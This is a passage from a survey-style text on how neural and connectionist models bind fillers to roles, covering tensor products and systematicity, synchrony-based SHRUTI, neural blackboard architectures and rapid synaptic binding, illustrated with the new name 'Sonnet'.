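In the matrix for "Sonnet thanked Mary", Sonnet's vector appears as the left-hand column only because each role vector in the example has a single non-zero number. If the agent vector is instead (0.6, 0.8) and the patient vector is (−0.8, 0.6), the roles are still orthonormal, but the rows of S become (−0.44, 1.08) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying S by the new agent vector still gives Sonnet's vector, (0.6, 0.8), although no row or column of S equals it.

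In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990), Fodor and McLaughlin objected to Smolensky's method. They stipulated that in a classical system, a part must be physically present whenever the whole is. For example, the word "John" is on the page whenever the sentence "John loves Mary" is. The parts of a tensor product need not be present in this sense. They argued that absent parts cannot cause anything, so no process in the network can respond to them. On this view, the matrix may represent a sentence's structure, but it does not have that structure itself.

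They were right that only the activations of the binding units affect the rest of the network. But these activations depend on the fillers and their roles in a regular way, so multiplying them by a role vector produces the correct filler. Chalmers accepted this reply but thought it did little to support connectionism, because a network that always unpacks a sentence before working on it is doing what a classical program does. His own experiment gives a better answer because its second network never unpacked the sentences, although the sentences all had the same simple form.

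Connectionists and their critics also disagreed about what such a success would mean. The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought that classical theories require a representation's parts to be explicitly present, so a network that works without explicit parts is a real alternative. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn had defined a classical system as one whose representations have structure and whose operations are sensitive to that structure. He considered the explicit presence of the parts a detail of implementation, so a network like Smolensky's, if it worked, would have a new kind of language of thought. Aydede also noted that Fodor and McLaughlin had barely argued for their causal claim, and judged that nobody yet knew whether it was true.

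*Connectionist Languages of Thought* likewise argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion holds despite the examples offered by Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. But Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* uses tensor products to argue that connectionists can explain systematic representation without implementing a classical system. Much of this dispute is about what counts as "classical", which has little bearing on whether a network can handle Sonnet, because the matrix returns the right filler under either description.

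Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection was that connectionists have to explain why minds must be systematic. Hadley, a cognitive scientist at Simon Fraser University, answered that this argument favours classical systems no more than it favours some connectionist ones. Smolensky's network supports his answer to some extent. Its binding units multiply whatever vectors they receive, so if it can represent John as lover and Mary as beloved, it can also represent the reverse, and preventing this would take extra machinery. But a designer chose that wiring, so the network does not show that a brain would develop it or that training would produce it. Fodor (1997) still rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*. *On being systematically connectionist* found no major defender of the classical view who had conceded the point in print.

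### Binding in simulated neurons

Real neurons communicate in brief pulses called spikes, and their activity is noisy. In 2009 Hadley wrote that nobody knew whether the brain could carry out vector binding. *Biological cognition* shows how it might. Circular convolution is equivalent to applying a fixed linear transformation to both vectors, multiplying the results number by number, and reversing the transformation. Ordinary weighted connections can perform the transformations, and small groups of simulated spiking neurons can multiply each pair of numbers. The same network can recover a filler if another fixed transformation first rearranges the role vector. In a demonstration with short vectors, the recovered vectors were close to the originals but noisy enough to need cleaning up.

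The draft's chapter on memory describes a larger model by Xuan Choo of Eliasmith's laboratory. The model remembers a list by binding each item to its position and adding the result to a running total. To recall the third item, it unbinds the third position and cleans up the answer. Like people, it remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and it usually put misplaced items close to their correct positions. Choo set the model's two adjustable parameters using other experiments, rather than tuning them to produce these results.

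When the researchers ran the model's equations directly, without simulating neurons, the results no longer matched human memory. Keeping all the vectors at a constant length did not restore the match. The researchers attributed the difference to the fact that neurons have a maximum firing rate, which limits the size of large vectors without fixing their length. The chapter also reports that a learning rule based on the timing of spikes can train connections to perform circular convolution, so a designer does not have to set every weight by hand. The designer still decides in advance that the network should learn this operation.

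In 2012, Eliasmith and his colleagues published Spaun, a model with 2.5 million simulated neurons that combines many of these parts. Spaun looks at images of digits and symbols and writes its answers with a simulated arm. Its eight tasks include recalling a list, identifying the digit in a given position, and working out how to continue a pattern. This is good evidence that vector binding can work in a large network of spiking neurons with a fixed connection structure. But Spaun's fillers come from a small, fixed vocabulary of digits, so it never has to find a vector for an unfamiliar word or add one to its clean-up list.

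## Feldman's objection and binding by synchronous firing

Vector binding combines a role and its filler into a new pattern of activation. Another family of models leaves both unchanged and pairs them by making them fire at the same moments. Feldman favoured this approach for new names in his 2013 review.

Feldman's review divides the "neural binding problem" into four problems: the general coordination of brain activity, the joining of visual features such as colour and shape, the subjective unity of perception, and variable binding. Feldman's objection to fixed connections concerns only variable binding, where a variable is a role that different fillers can occupy.

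### The argument from a new person

Hearing about Sonnet for the first time gives a listener, in Feldman's words, "a new person to consider as a possible filler for variable roles", along with new facts to reason from. Van der Velde and de Kamps quote this passage and report the argument Feldman built on it. Feldman called a model "static" if it binds fillers to roles through connections that are already in place. Such a model cannot represent a new statement about Sonnet, because the connections it would need cannot be in place before the listener has heard of her. A model that marks bindings with a changeable label, such as the timing of firing, avoids this problem because any filler and any role can carry the same label.

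Shastri and Ajjanagadde had already made a similar argument in *From simple associations to systematic reasoning* (1990). They pointed out that a scheme that binds by changing connection strengths needs a connection between every role and every possible filler. They believed people know hundreds of thousands of concepts, which would make the number of connections enormous. They also thought that ordinary connections change too slowly for effortless inferences, in which each step seems to take only tens of milliseconds. The alternatives they listed included Feldman's own 1982 proposal, which used "dynamic connections".

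### How SHRUTI passes a binding along

Feldman illustrated binding by timing with SHRUTI, a model that Shastri and Ajjanagadde designed to explain how people draw inferences without noticing. In one of their examples, the wolf is about to attack Little Red Riding Hood when he hears woodcutters nearby and decides to wait. Readers immediately understand why he waits, although this requires a chain of inferences about a child's scream, the people who would hear it, and what they might do to a wolf.

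SHRUTI has a node for each item, such as John or Mary, and a node for each role, such as giver or recipient. Every active node fires one short pulse per cycle. In the 1990 report, a cycle lasts about 10 milliseconds and a pulse about 1 millisecond. A node's phase is the point in the cycle at which it fires, and a role is bound to an item when their nodes fire in the same phase.

To represent "John gives Mary a book", the nodes for John and giver might fire at the start of each cycle, those for Mary and recipient 3 milliseconds after the start, and those for the book and the given object 6 milliseconds after it. The exact times don't matter as long as the members of each pair fire together and different pairs fire at different times.

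The system also contains the rule that if someone gives a recipient an object, the recipient owns that object. This rule consists of one connection from recipient to owner and another from given object to owned object. The giver plays no part in the conclusion, so the giver node needs no connection here. A role node that receives a pulse fires one cycle later, which keeps it in the same phase. The recipient's pulse at 3 milliseconds therefore makes the owner node fire at 13 milliseconds, just as Mary's node fires again. The owner role is now bound to Mary. A second rule, that owners can sell what they own, passes the same phases to two more roles:

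| Cycle | In phase with John | In phase with Mary | In phase with the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | giver | recipient | given object |
| 2 | giver | recipient, owner | given object, owned object |
| 3 | giver | recipient, owner, possible seller | given object, owned object, object for sale |

The two inferences together take about 20 milliseconds. All the rules that apply can operate at once, so the time depends on the length of the chain of inferences, not on how many rules the system has. Shastri and Ajjanagadde wanted the system to work with millions of rules.

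The connections from recipient to owner carry whatever phase they receive. If a spare node stood for Sonnet and fired in phase with recipient, the owner node would fire in phase with it one cycle later, as it did with Mary. The system would not need a new connection between Sonnet and ownership. This is the best case for Feldman's view, although it assumes that the spare node exists and that something has made it fire at the right time.

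### The limits of timing

A 10-millisecond cycle has room for ten 1-millisecond pulses, so SHRUTI could keep at most ten items apart. Shastri and Ajjanagadde lowered this to about seven to allow for noise. They did not see the limit as a weakness, because people also seem to keep only about seven things in mind at once. The limit applies to items rather than bindings, so Mary uses only one phase in the last row of the table even though she fills three roles.

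Small differences in how long signals take to travel also limit how many links a pulse can cross. Shastri and Ajjanagadde considered links whose delays vary by up to 5% of the width of a pulse. With seven items spread evenly over a cycle, the gap between neighbouring pulses is about 0.4 of a pulse width, so each pulse can drift by about 0.2 of a width before confusion becomes likely. In the worst case, a pulse drifts that far after four links. With five items, the gaps are wider and a pulse can cross ten links. Shastri and Ajjanagadde suggested using a group of nodes for each role, instead of a single node, to make the timing more reliable.

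The basic system also cannot represent two new facts that use the same predicate (verb or relation). Suppose John gives Mary a book and Mary gives John a pen. The giver and recipient nodes each have to fire in phase with both John and Mary, and the given-object node has to fire in phase with both the book and the pen. The firing pattern would be the same if John had given Mary the pen and Mary had given John the book.

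Shastri and Ajjanagadde's solution was to give the system several copies of each predicate. Van der Velde and de Kamps (2002), in *Synchrony in the Eye of the Beholder*, objected that this sacrifices systematicity. A child who learns from John's gift that recipients become owners would strengthen the connections between one copy of "give" and one copy of "own". The connections between the other copies, which were inactive, would not change. If another copy represented the next gift, the child could not apply the rule. Over many examples, the child might learn the rule for every copy, but would have to learn it several times. Van der Velde and de Kamps also argued that copies do not solve the problem for sentences such as "John knows that Mary knows John", because one statement is part of the other and the two cannot simply go into separate copies.

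Nested clauses cause a related difficulty. Love (1998) objected that shared timing does not indicate which unit is the role and which is the filler. He compared it to grouping, since both units have the same phase. This ambiguity causes little trouble in "John gives Mary a book", because John and giver are different kinds of node. But a filler can also be a whole statement, as in "Mary knows that Bill loves Anna", and Love thought synchrony was unsuitable for such complex bindings.

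In 2008, Feldman, Barrett and Mac Dermed proposed replacing phases with short signatures, small patterns of activity that travel from node to node. A role and a filler with the same signature are bound. For example, three lines that can each be on or off provide eight signatures, or seven if all lines being off means no binding. Lange and Dyer had proposed signatures in 1989, but Feldman and his colleagues built them into a system like SHRUTI and tested it in a simulation with simple neuron-like units. The system could represent several instances of the same predicate and match expressions with unfilled roles. Signatures should be less sensitive than phases to small differences in delay, because they do not depend on the exact moment of a pulse. As with phases, though, some part of the network has to detect that two signatures match.

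### Detecting the synchrony

Van der Velde and de Kamps focused their criticism on the detection of synchrony. They compared the brain to an office building at night. Someone on the pavement can see that the lights are on in rooms 1, 6 and 8, and might conclude that the people there are working together. A person in room 6 cannot see the other windows and has to find out some other way, such as by telephoning. Similarly, a researcher who records from two neurons can see that they fire together, but their synchrony affects behaviour only if something inside the brain responds to it, just as the stickers in the earlier example are useful only if somebody looks at them.

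Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, illustrate the problem with a task in which a person has to press a left-hand button on seeing a red triangle and a blue square, and a right-hand button on seeing a blue triangle and a red square. Both displays activate the same neurons, and only the timing of their firing differs. A later neuron that adds its inputs over the whole cycle receives the same total from both displays. It could respond correctly if it had stronger connections from one combination of features, but it would then be a dedicated unit for that combination, which synchrony was supposed to make unnecessary.

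In their 2002 paper, van der Velde and de Kamps found such units in several models that rely on synchrony. Hummel and Holyoak's LISA represents "John loves Mary" by firing the unit for John in phase with the lover role and, at a different time, the unit for Mary in phase with the beloved role. But LISA also has units for word-role pairs and whole propositions. According to van der Velde and de Kamps, it needs the proposition unit to answer "who does John love?". Synchrony ensures that the units for "John loves Mary" become active and those for "Mary loves John" do not. But only one proposition can be active at a time, because the proposition units do not themselves depend on timing. If "John loves Mary" and "Susan loves Bill" were active together, LISA could confuse who loves whom.

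SHRUTI similarly has a "fact node" for each fact in its long-term memory, which becomes active when the current firing pattern matches the fact. The fact node for "John gave Mary a book" receives a steady input whenever the predicate "give" is in use. Pulses from each active role interrupt this input unless the correct filler fires at the same time and cancels the interruption. If Mary fires in phase with recipient and the book with given object, nothing interrupts the input and the fact node switches on. If John fires in phase with recipient instead, the node stays off.

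In 2015, van der Velde and de Kamps argued that SHRUTI needs this fact node to infer that Mary owns the book. To infer that Sonnet owns a book, it would therefore need a fact node for "John gives Sonnet a book", suitably connected to John, Sonnet, the book and their roles, and more such nodes for everything else someone might say about Sonnet. Feldman's example rules this out, because nobody can have stored facts about a person they have only just heard of. On this account, SHRUTI fails for the reason Feldman gave for rejecting static models.

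Van der Velde and de Kamps added that whether signals are synchronous depends on where one measures them. Suppose two nodes fire at the same moment, but one node's signal takes 2 milliseconds longer to reach the fact node. The signals arrive at different times, so the fact node does not respond. If the node with the longer path fires 2 milliseconds before the other, the signals arrive together and the fact node treats the items as bound. In both cases, a researcher recording from the two nodes would be wrong about whether the fact node treats the items as bound. For arbitrary bindings to work, the paths would have to preserve the timing for every possible combination of nodes.

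This is a serious practical constraint, but Shastri and Ajjanagadde had partly dealt with it in 1990. If every link has the same delay, a role node can compensate by shortening its own waiting time. With a delay of 2 milliseconds, a pulse that leaves the recipient node at 3 milliseconds reaches the owner node at 5, and the owner node waits 8 milliseconds and fires at 13. Their calculation about drift covers small departures from equal delays, but not large differences between distant parts of a brain, where the criticism is stronger.

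### Passing a phase and retrieving a fact

SHRUTI needs fact nodes to answer questions from memory, but not to draw inferences from new information. The claim that it needs one for every inference confuses these two operations. When the system is told that John has given Mary a book, the rule passes Mary's phase from the recipient role to the owner role without using a fact node. Shastri and Ajjanagadde say explicitly that they need hard-wired connections between roles and fillers only for long-term facts.

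In their example, someone asks whether Mary can sell a particular book, and the system runs its rules backwards. The phases for Mary and the book pass from the roles in "can sell" to those in "own", then to those in "give" and "buy", so the question becomes whether someone gave Mary the book or she bought it. The fact node for "John gave Mary the book" matches the first possibility, switches on, and sends back a signal that produces the answer "yes". The system would not answer "yes" without that fact node or another stored fact that supports the conclusion.

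Van der Velde and de Kamps are therefore right that SHRUTI's long-term memory cannot supply facts about Sonnet. But Feldman's listener does not have to retrieve the fact from long-term memory, because the speaker has just supplied it. A rule can pass on Sonnet's phase without a stored statement about her.

Their more general point, that behaviour requires detection, is harder to answer. Even when the owner node fires in phase with Sonnet's node, a listener must still detect this to answer "who owns the book?" In 2002, van der Velde and de Kamps argued that a unit that detects the coincidence of two others is in effect a dedicated unit for their combination. This is true of a detector with fixed connections from the units for red and triangle, but not of every possible detector.

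The question could open a gate from the owner node to a common line that runs to one detector for each name. Each detector would respond only when its own item fires at the same time as a pulse on the line. The detector for Sonnet could then signal the answer to "who owns the book?", "who received the book?" or "who is brilliant?", depending on which gate was open. The small language with 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs would need 1,000 detectors and 300 gates, instead of 300,000 units for the pairings.

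The gates, the common line, the detectors and the connections from recipient to owner would all have to be in place before the sentence arrives. A model that uses timing therefore also relies on existing connections, so Feldman's contrast between static models and label models does not hold. Van der Velde and de Kamps drew this conclusion too, and proposed a "blackboard" of reusable connections instead of a label. But existing connections can be general enough to serve any filler, so timing may still be able to bind a new filler to a familiar role.

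To handle Sonnet, SHRUTI would still need a way for a spare node to come to stand for her, and for that node to become linked to the sound of her name so that the listener can later say it. Shastri and Ajjanagadde also left open how a sentence makes the right nodes fire together. They suggested that something like Francis Crick's proposed "searchlight" could do this by sending bursts of activity to selected groups of neurons. For "Mary bought a Porsche", it would send one burst to the nodes for Mary and buyer, and a slightly later one to the nodes for the Porsche and the bought object. This would require working out the roles from the sentence, which is a large part of understanding it. If the searchlight could join Sonnet to a role only through a connection trained for that pair, the original problem would return.

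The binding also disappears when the firing stops. Cer and O'Reilly point out that synchrony leaves no memory of its own, so a listener who relied on it alone could not answer a question about Sonnet the next day. Hummel and Holyoak added a memory that uses dedicated units to store combinations. Cer and O'Reilly doubted that this would be efficient, because they thought that all experiences leave lasting traces, so the number of units would soon become very large. They also asked why a model that can store combinations efficiently should need synchrony as well. One possible answer is that phases can represent a new statement before the slower process of storing it is complete.

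### Evidence from the brain

The biological case for synchrony came mainly from studies of vision. In a typical experiment, researchers recorded from two groups of neurons that responded to different parts of the visual field. The two groups fired in synchrony when one bar of light moved across both parts, but not when two bars moved in opposite directions. Shastri and Ajjanagadde cited related recordings from the visual cortex of cats, and suggested that the brain might use the same mechanism to mark Mary as both recipient and owner. They said they could not claim that the brain represents rules and facts this way.

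These experiments also test for less precise timing than SHRUTI needs. Van der Velde and de Kamps report that researchers usually count spikes as synchronous if they occur within 10 milliseconds of each other, which is the length of a whole cycle in the 1990 model. Actual spikes may be closer together than that, but meeting this criterion does not show that neurons can keep seven items apart within 10 milliseconds. A slower version of SHRUTI could give each of seven items a 10-millisecond slot. Each cycle would then last 70 milliseconds and a chain of four inferences about 280, still fast enough for the effortless reasoning that Shastri and Ajjanagadde wanted to explain.

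The interpretation was controversial even for vision. Christoph von der Malsburg originally proposed that a neuron could simultaneously signal how strongly it was responding, through its firing rate, and which group it belonged to, through its synchrony with other neurons. Shadlen and Movshon (1999), two neurophysiologists, set out their doubts about this theory after it had inspired a great deal of experimental work.

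Feldman acknowledged in 2013 that no model of variable binding had direct experimental support, including the ones he preferred. An experiment published the following year gave some support to binding through existing connections. As van der Velde and de Kamps describe it, Wang and colleagues identified a pathway between the hippocampus, a region important for forming memories, and part of the parietal cortex, then strengthened it by repeatedly stimulating the brain with magnetic pulses. Afterwards, people were better at remembering arbitrary pairs of faces and written words, and the improvement lasted up to 24 hours. This shows that an existing pathway can help people associate items they have never seen together, but it doesn't explain how the brain assigns roles, because remembering that a face went with a word does not require knowing who did what to whom.

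The debate about visual binding has also continued. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, published in September 2026, cites cases in which people see the wrong combinations of colour and movement. Such errors suggest that the brain has to solve a real problem when it joins visual features, but Feldman treated that problem as separate from binding fillers to roles. In 2024, *A Concept-Value Network as a Brain Model* still described variable binding as unsolved.

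## Binding a new word through existing connections

A network can bind things by opening a path between them, instead of marking the binding by the timing of pulses. Van der Velde and de Kamps described such a network, which they called a neural blackboard, in *Neural blackboard architectures of combinatorial structures in cognition* (2006). The blackboard holds a sentence briefly and can then hold another.

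In this model, each known word has a word assembly, a group of neurons that become active together when someone hears or thinks of the word. The blackboard consists of noun assemblies (N1, N2 and so on), verb assemblies (V1, V2) and sentence assemblies (S1, S2), which belong to grammatical types instead of particular words. Van der Velde and de Kamps thought that about 100 noun and 100 verb assemblies would be enough, because people can hold only a few sentences in mind at once.

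### How the blackboard holds a sentence

Each path from one assembly to another has a gate made of inhibitory neurons, which suppress the neurons they connect to. When assembly X becomes active, it excites an inhibitory neuron that blocks the path to assembly Y. A control signal can excite a second inhibitory neuron that suppresses the first, and activity then flows from X to Y.

For some gates, the control signal comes from a "delay assembly", a small population of neurons that acts as a working memory. It switches on when X and Y are active at the same time, and keeps firing for a while after they are no longer active. The gate stays open and X and Y stay bound for as long as the delay assembly fires.

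Van der Velde and de Kamps used the example "Tom owns a book" in 2015. Hearing "Tom" activates Tom's word assembly and a free noun assembly, N1. The delay assembly between them switches on and binds them. "Owns" binds to V1 in the same way. Other circuits, which handle grammar, detect a noun followed by a verb and link N1 to V1 as its subject through the sentence assembly S1. "Book" binds to N2, which then binds to V1 as its theme, the thing owned.

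The theme role has a grid of delay assemblies, with a row for each noun assembly and a column for each verb assembly. To bind "book" as the theme, the grammatical circuits open the theme gates of every noun assembly and every verb assembly. Only N2 and V1 are active at that moment, so the only delay assembly that switches on is the one where their row and column meet. The grammatical circuits can send the same signal whatever the noun and verb are, so the model can represent sentences that are new to it.

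The question "What does Tom own?" activates the word assemblies for "Tom" and "own", and activity passes through the open gates to N1 and V1. Because the question is about the theme, a control signal opens the theme gates. Activity then flows from V1 through N2 to the word assembly for "book".

If the blackboard holds several sentences, their verb assemblies compete. Suppose it holds "cat chases mouse", "mouse chases cat" and "cat bites dog", and the question is "Whom does the cat chase?" The verb assembly of the first sentence receives activity from both "chases" and "cat". The second receives activity only from "chases", because the cat is the theme there and the theme gates are still closed. The third receives activity only from "cat". The first assembly therefore wins and suppresses the others. The theme gates then open and lead to "mouse".

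Van der Velde and de Kamps simulated this case with 641 populations of neurons. A fixed sequence of control signals, lasting less than 0.4 seconds, produced the right answer. The delay assemblies for all three sentences were already active when the simulation began, so the simulation tested how the network retrieves an answer but not how it builds a sentence. Every word also had a word assembly from the start.

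The blackboard also avoids a problem that synchrony has with "John gives Mary a book and Mary gives John a pen". John's word assembly can bind to one noun assembly as the giver of the book and to another as the recipient of the pen. Shastri objected that using several noun and verb assemblies amounts to copying, which van der Velde and de Kamps had criticised in his model. They replied that "give" and "own" each have only one word assembly, however many sentences they appear in. The rule that recipients become owners links these two words and their roles, so the network needs to learn it only once.

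### Reaching every word without a direct link

Feldman had assumed that a new statement needs new connections. Van der Velde and de Kamps agreed that two words can't be related without some path between them, and cited patients whose brain halves are no longer connected. If such a patient sees "hammer" on the left and "nail" on the right, each half recognises one word, but the patient is unaware of any relation between them.

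A path can be indirect, however. Van der Velde and de Kamps compared the brain to the world's airports. Few small airports have direct flights to each other, but a passenger can travel between any two airports through a national hub and a continental one. A small-world network has many local links and a few long-range ones, and any two of its points are only a few steps apart. There is good evidence that the brain's connections have roughly this form.

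In the blackboard, words connect through noun and verb assemblies, which serve as hubs. A typical English-speaking 17-year-old knows more than 60,000 words. Linking every pair directly would take about 1.8 billion connections, whereas linking each word to 100 noun or verb assemblies would take about six million, plus 10,000 for each grid.

Binding words to roles requires gates as well as short paths. The small-world structure makes every word reachable, and the gates determine which words activity reaches in a given sentence. Without the gates, "cat", "chases" and "mouse" would activate one another whichever animal did the chasing.

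Hadley thought that the model would need about 60 million binding circuits. He calculated that connecting 5,000 nouns to 3,000 verbs would take 15 million circuits for the agent role alone. Van der Velde and de Kamps replied that the grid has only 10,000 circuits, because it connects 100 noun assemblies to 100 verb assemblies rather than individual nouns to individual verbs. But they accepted that linking Hadley's 8,000 words to these assemblies would take another 800,000.

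Other commentators pointed out a more serious problem with these links. In the original design, every known noun has its own gated connection to every noun assembly. A new noun has no such connections, so it could not get onto the blackboard, and Feldman's objection was correct here.

### A second blackboard for sounds

In reply, van der Velde and de Kamps proposed treating a word as a structure too, made of speech sounds, and they used this solution against Feldman in 2015. A speaker may meet new words throughout life, but a language has few sounds, and they become familiar early. The model therefore has a second blackboard that binds sounds into words.

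This second blackboard has about 100 temporary word assemblies (W1, W2 and so on), which any word can use. In the 2015 example, the listener hears "Sonnet owns a book". The units for "so", "nn" and "et" become active and bind to a free assembly, W1. W1 then binds to a noun assembly in the sentence blackboard, just as Tom's word assembly did, and the rest of the sentence is built as before.

The question "Who owns the book?" activates "own" and "book", and the control signals open the gates for the subject. Activity flows from the verb assembly to the noun assembly, on to W1, and then to "so", "nn" and "et", which lets the listener say the name. The network never needs a stored representation of Sonnet or a connection made specially for her.

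The second blackboard also reduces the number of circuits. Known words use it too, so the number of links between words and noun assemblies no longer grows with vocabulary. Van der Velde and de Kamps estimated that the whole system would need between 100,000 and a million binding circuits, whether the speaker knows 8,000 words or 60,000.

This answers Feldman's claim that existing connections cannot, in principle, handle a new name. However, van der Velde and de Kamps offered only a diagram and an argument, and did not simulate the Sonnet example. They also warned that the units in the diagram were not meant as a real theory of speech sounds. The words "cat" and "act" contain the same three sounds, so W1 would also have to record the order of the sounds, for example with separate gates for each position.

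The network also has to identify "Sonnet" as a noun before W1 can bind to a noun assembly. In 2006 van der Velde and de Kamps suggested that the sound of a new word might indicate whether it is a noun. Sound seems unreliable in English, where "book" and "run" can each be a noun or a verb. The position of "Sonnet" before "owns" is better evidence, and the grammatical circuits would have to use it.

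Van der Velde and de Kamps acknowledged the main restriction, which is that the parts and the ability to combine them must already have been learned. Newborn babies can distinguish the sounds of any language, but by the end of their first year they have specialised in the language around them and miss some contrasts that other languages use. An English speaker can therefore take in "Jabberwocky" at once but may struggle with a new word in an unfamiliar language. The restriction also applies to grammar, because the circuits that open the gates must already have learned the language's sentence patterns. Language models handle rare words in a comparable way, by breaking them into familiar pieces of text.

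Some evidence suggests that the brain separates words from sentence structure. In a brain-imaging experiment by Pallier and colleagues, one set of areas responded to the content of sentences, and another responded to their structure even when the words were meaningless. The result fits a model with separate assemblies for words and grammar, but it does not show that the brain uses gates and delay assemblies to connect them.

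### Variables that did not exist before

Hadley (2009) argued that some generalisations require people to create new variables almost instantly. His earlier paper on such cases, *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns* (2001), started from examples of human generalisation that Marcus and Phillips had published.

An invented game shows why this is harder than learning a name. A teacher explains that the correct reply to "fep lamp" is "lamp lamp fep", and the correct reply to "fep river" is "river river fep". Most people would then answer "fep candle" with "candle candle fep", and could do the same with a made-up word such as "blicket". They have learned a rule with a variable: whatever word follows "fep", they say it twice and then say "fep". No English sentence pattern contains that variable, so the player has to set it up after hearing two examples.

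The two blackboards solve part of this problem. "Blicket" can bind to a temporary word assembly through its sounds, and that assembly can hold the word while the player prepares a reply. But producing the reply requires a sequence of control signals. In the simulation, the designers supplied this sequence, which depended on the type of question. The inference from "give" to "own" similarly relied on a long-term association between the two verbs. To play the game, the network would need a new control sequence within seconds, and the model has no way to create one.

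A defender could reply that people already know how to copy and repeat words, and that the two examples only show them which operation to use. The variable would then be an old one in a new setting. That may be right for a game this simple, but the model would still need a way to choose and combine operations from examples. So the two-blackboard answer works for Feldman's example, where a new filler takes a familiar role, but does not resolve Hadley's objection, where the role is new.

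### Synapses that change within seconds

Like synchrony, the blackboard loses a binding when the firing stops, so remembering Sonnet the next day requires a longer-lasting mechanism. One possibility is a rapid change in synapses, the connections between neurons. This change only strengthens existing synapses, so it is consistent with the rule against new connections.

The best-known candidate is long-term potentiation in the hippocampus, in which a burst of activity strengthens synapses. Van der Velde and de Kamps report that a single burst can produce a change lasting one to three hours, and that repeated bursts can make it last at least a day. They describe a model by Norman and O'Reilly in which any two items that occur together, such as a person and a place, activate separate small groups of neurons in the hippocampus. Strengthened synapses join the groups, so later activity in one reactivates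 the other.

Some evidence suggests that the brain can do this for new people. Researchers recording from the brains of epilepsy patients have found neurons in and around the hippocampus that respond to both the picture and the name of a particular person. One patient had neurons that responded selectively to the researchers running the experiment, whom the patient had presumably met recently.

This kind of memory does not record roles by itself, so van der Velde and de Kamps proposed that the hippocampus also stores which delay assemblies were active on the blackboard. Reactivating these assemblies would reopen the same gates and restore the sentence. They noted that potentiation takes about one to four seconds, longer than a word lasts in normal speech, but that delay assemblies keep firing long enough for potentiation to occur.

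For Sonnet, the hippocampus would also have to store the bindings between W1 and the sounds of her name. By the next day, other sentences will have used W1 and the same noun assembly many times. Restoring yesterday's sentence would take over those assemblies again, so the system would need a way to keep the restored sentence from interfering with what the listener is currently hearing. Van der Velde and de Kamps do not discuss this problem in connection with their proposal.

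In *Variable binding by synaptic strength change*, Huyck (2009) tested two ways of binding by changing synapses in simulated networks. In the basic task, the network had to learn a pairing between a letter and a number, and later forget it. Each of the ten letters and ten numbers had its own assembly of 160 neurons.

In the first scheme, synaptic changes last until later activity reverses them. Over about ten seconds of simulated time, a separate binding group of 400 neurons became linked to both the letter and the number. When Huyck presented one member of a pair, the network retrieved the other in 96% of tests. In 99.2% of tests with unpaired items, including those after the network was supposed to have forgotten a pair, it correctly retrieved nothing. The combined score was 97.5%. Random firing in the binding group helped to erase old pairings over about a minute.

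The first scheme was also fragile. Each letter or number neuron had 16 connections to the binding group, and changing this to 15 or 17 reduced the combined score to 91.1% or 85.9%, respectively. Huyck traced the difficulty to a conflict between keeping the letters and numbers stable and making the pairings between them easy to erase.

The second scheme uses synaptic changes that fade on their own. Each time two connected neurons fire together, the strength of their synapse rises by 0.1, up to a maximum of 1. Each step of the simulation represents 10 milliseconds, so a binding can reach full strength in ten steps, or 100 milliseconds. When the first neuron of the pair does not fire, the strength falls by 0.004 per step and reaches zero after 250 steps, or 2.5 seconds. With this scheme, all 100 pairings were formed and later erased.

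By making the decay slower and the learning periods shorter, Huyck got one network to hold 30 pairings at once. The pairings did not need continuous firing to maintain them, which matters because firing uses a lot of energy. The table compares the two schemes with synchrony and the blackboard, using Huyck's estimates and simulation results:

| Method | Time to bind | How long the binding lasts | Bindings at once |
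|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrony | Tens of milliseconds | While the bound items fire | About 10 |
| Blackboard gates | Tens of milliseconds | While the delay assembly fires | Many |
| Fading synaptic change | About 100 milliseconds | 2.5 to 10 seconds, depending on the rate of decay | 30 in one simulation |
| Lasting synaptic change | About 10 seconds | Until erased, which took about a minute | One in the simulation, many in principle |

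Huyck also used the fading scheme for sentences. The network had three nouns, three verbs, and two frames with slots such as actor, object and location. It represented "Jody loves Pat" by binding "loves", "Jody" and "Pat" to their slots one after another, at 0.2 seconds each. It could also place one frame inside another, as in "Jody said Pat went to the store". The network formed every correct binding, and 10 of 1,300 checks for wrong bindings found one, for a combined score of 99.6%.

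These results show that synapses could change quickly enough to bind a word while someone is listening. But Huyck supplied the roles by activating the right slot, word and grammatical rule together at each step. Each slot also already had synapses to every noun that could fill it. This is easy to arrange with three nouns, but Shastri and Ajjanagadde had rejected it for a full vocabulary.

A new name would also need its own assembly before it could bind to anything. In the letter and number task, each assembly formed over 20 half-second presentations, and Huyck decided in advance which neurons would belong to it. A listener hearing of Sonnet for the first time has no such assembly for her. Combining fading synapses with the sound blackboard might solve this, because the sounds already have assemblies and the temporary word assemblies could serve as the reusable slots.

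### Learning words from scenes

Some critics objected to the blackboard because its designers had wired it by hand. Bod, Fitz and Zuidema thought a connectionist model should explain learning. Van der Velde and de Kamps answered that some brain circuits, such as those that detect the orientation of lines, are largely in place at birth. They accepted that simple learning rules might never produce an architecture like theirs.

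A more recent model starts with less knowledge of language. In *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain*, Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou (2025) simulated several brain areas, typically with a million neurons each and random connections within and between areas. At each step, only the neurons with the strongest input fire, about a thousand in an area of a million. When a neuron fires just after another that connects to it, the synapse between them becomes about 5% stronger. With repetition, groups of neurons that fire together become stable assemblies.

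The system learned words from short sentences, each presented with a representation of the matching scene. For "the dog jumps", the visual assembly for a dog and the motor assembly for jumping were active throughout the sentence. The input didn't indicate which word went with which assembly. The system could store words in two areas, one with strong connections to vision and the other to movement.

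The system could separate nouns from verbs because each word recurs alongside different words. Every time the system received "dog", the visual assembly for a dog was active, while the action varied. A stable assembly for "dog" therefore formed in the first area, while the word activated a shifting set of neurons in the second. After the system had received "dog" with seven different verbs, only about 30% of the set in the second area stayed the same as firing continued, compared with 100% in the first. The system needed about ten sentences per word to learn the meanings of all its words and whether each was a noun or a verb.

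In a second stage, Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou taught the system word order by giving it sentences paired with scenes in which the agent, action and patient were already identified. It learned the order of subject, verb and object by strengthening connections between the areas for roles and those for grammatical positions. It then produced the correct sentences for new scenes, including two sentences they had kept out of training, one with an object and one without. The number of sentences it needed grew roughly in proportion to its vocabulary.

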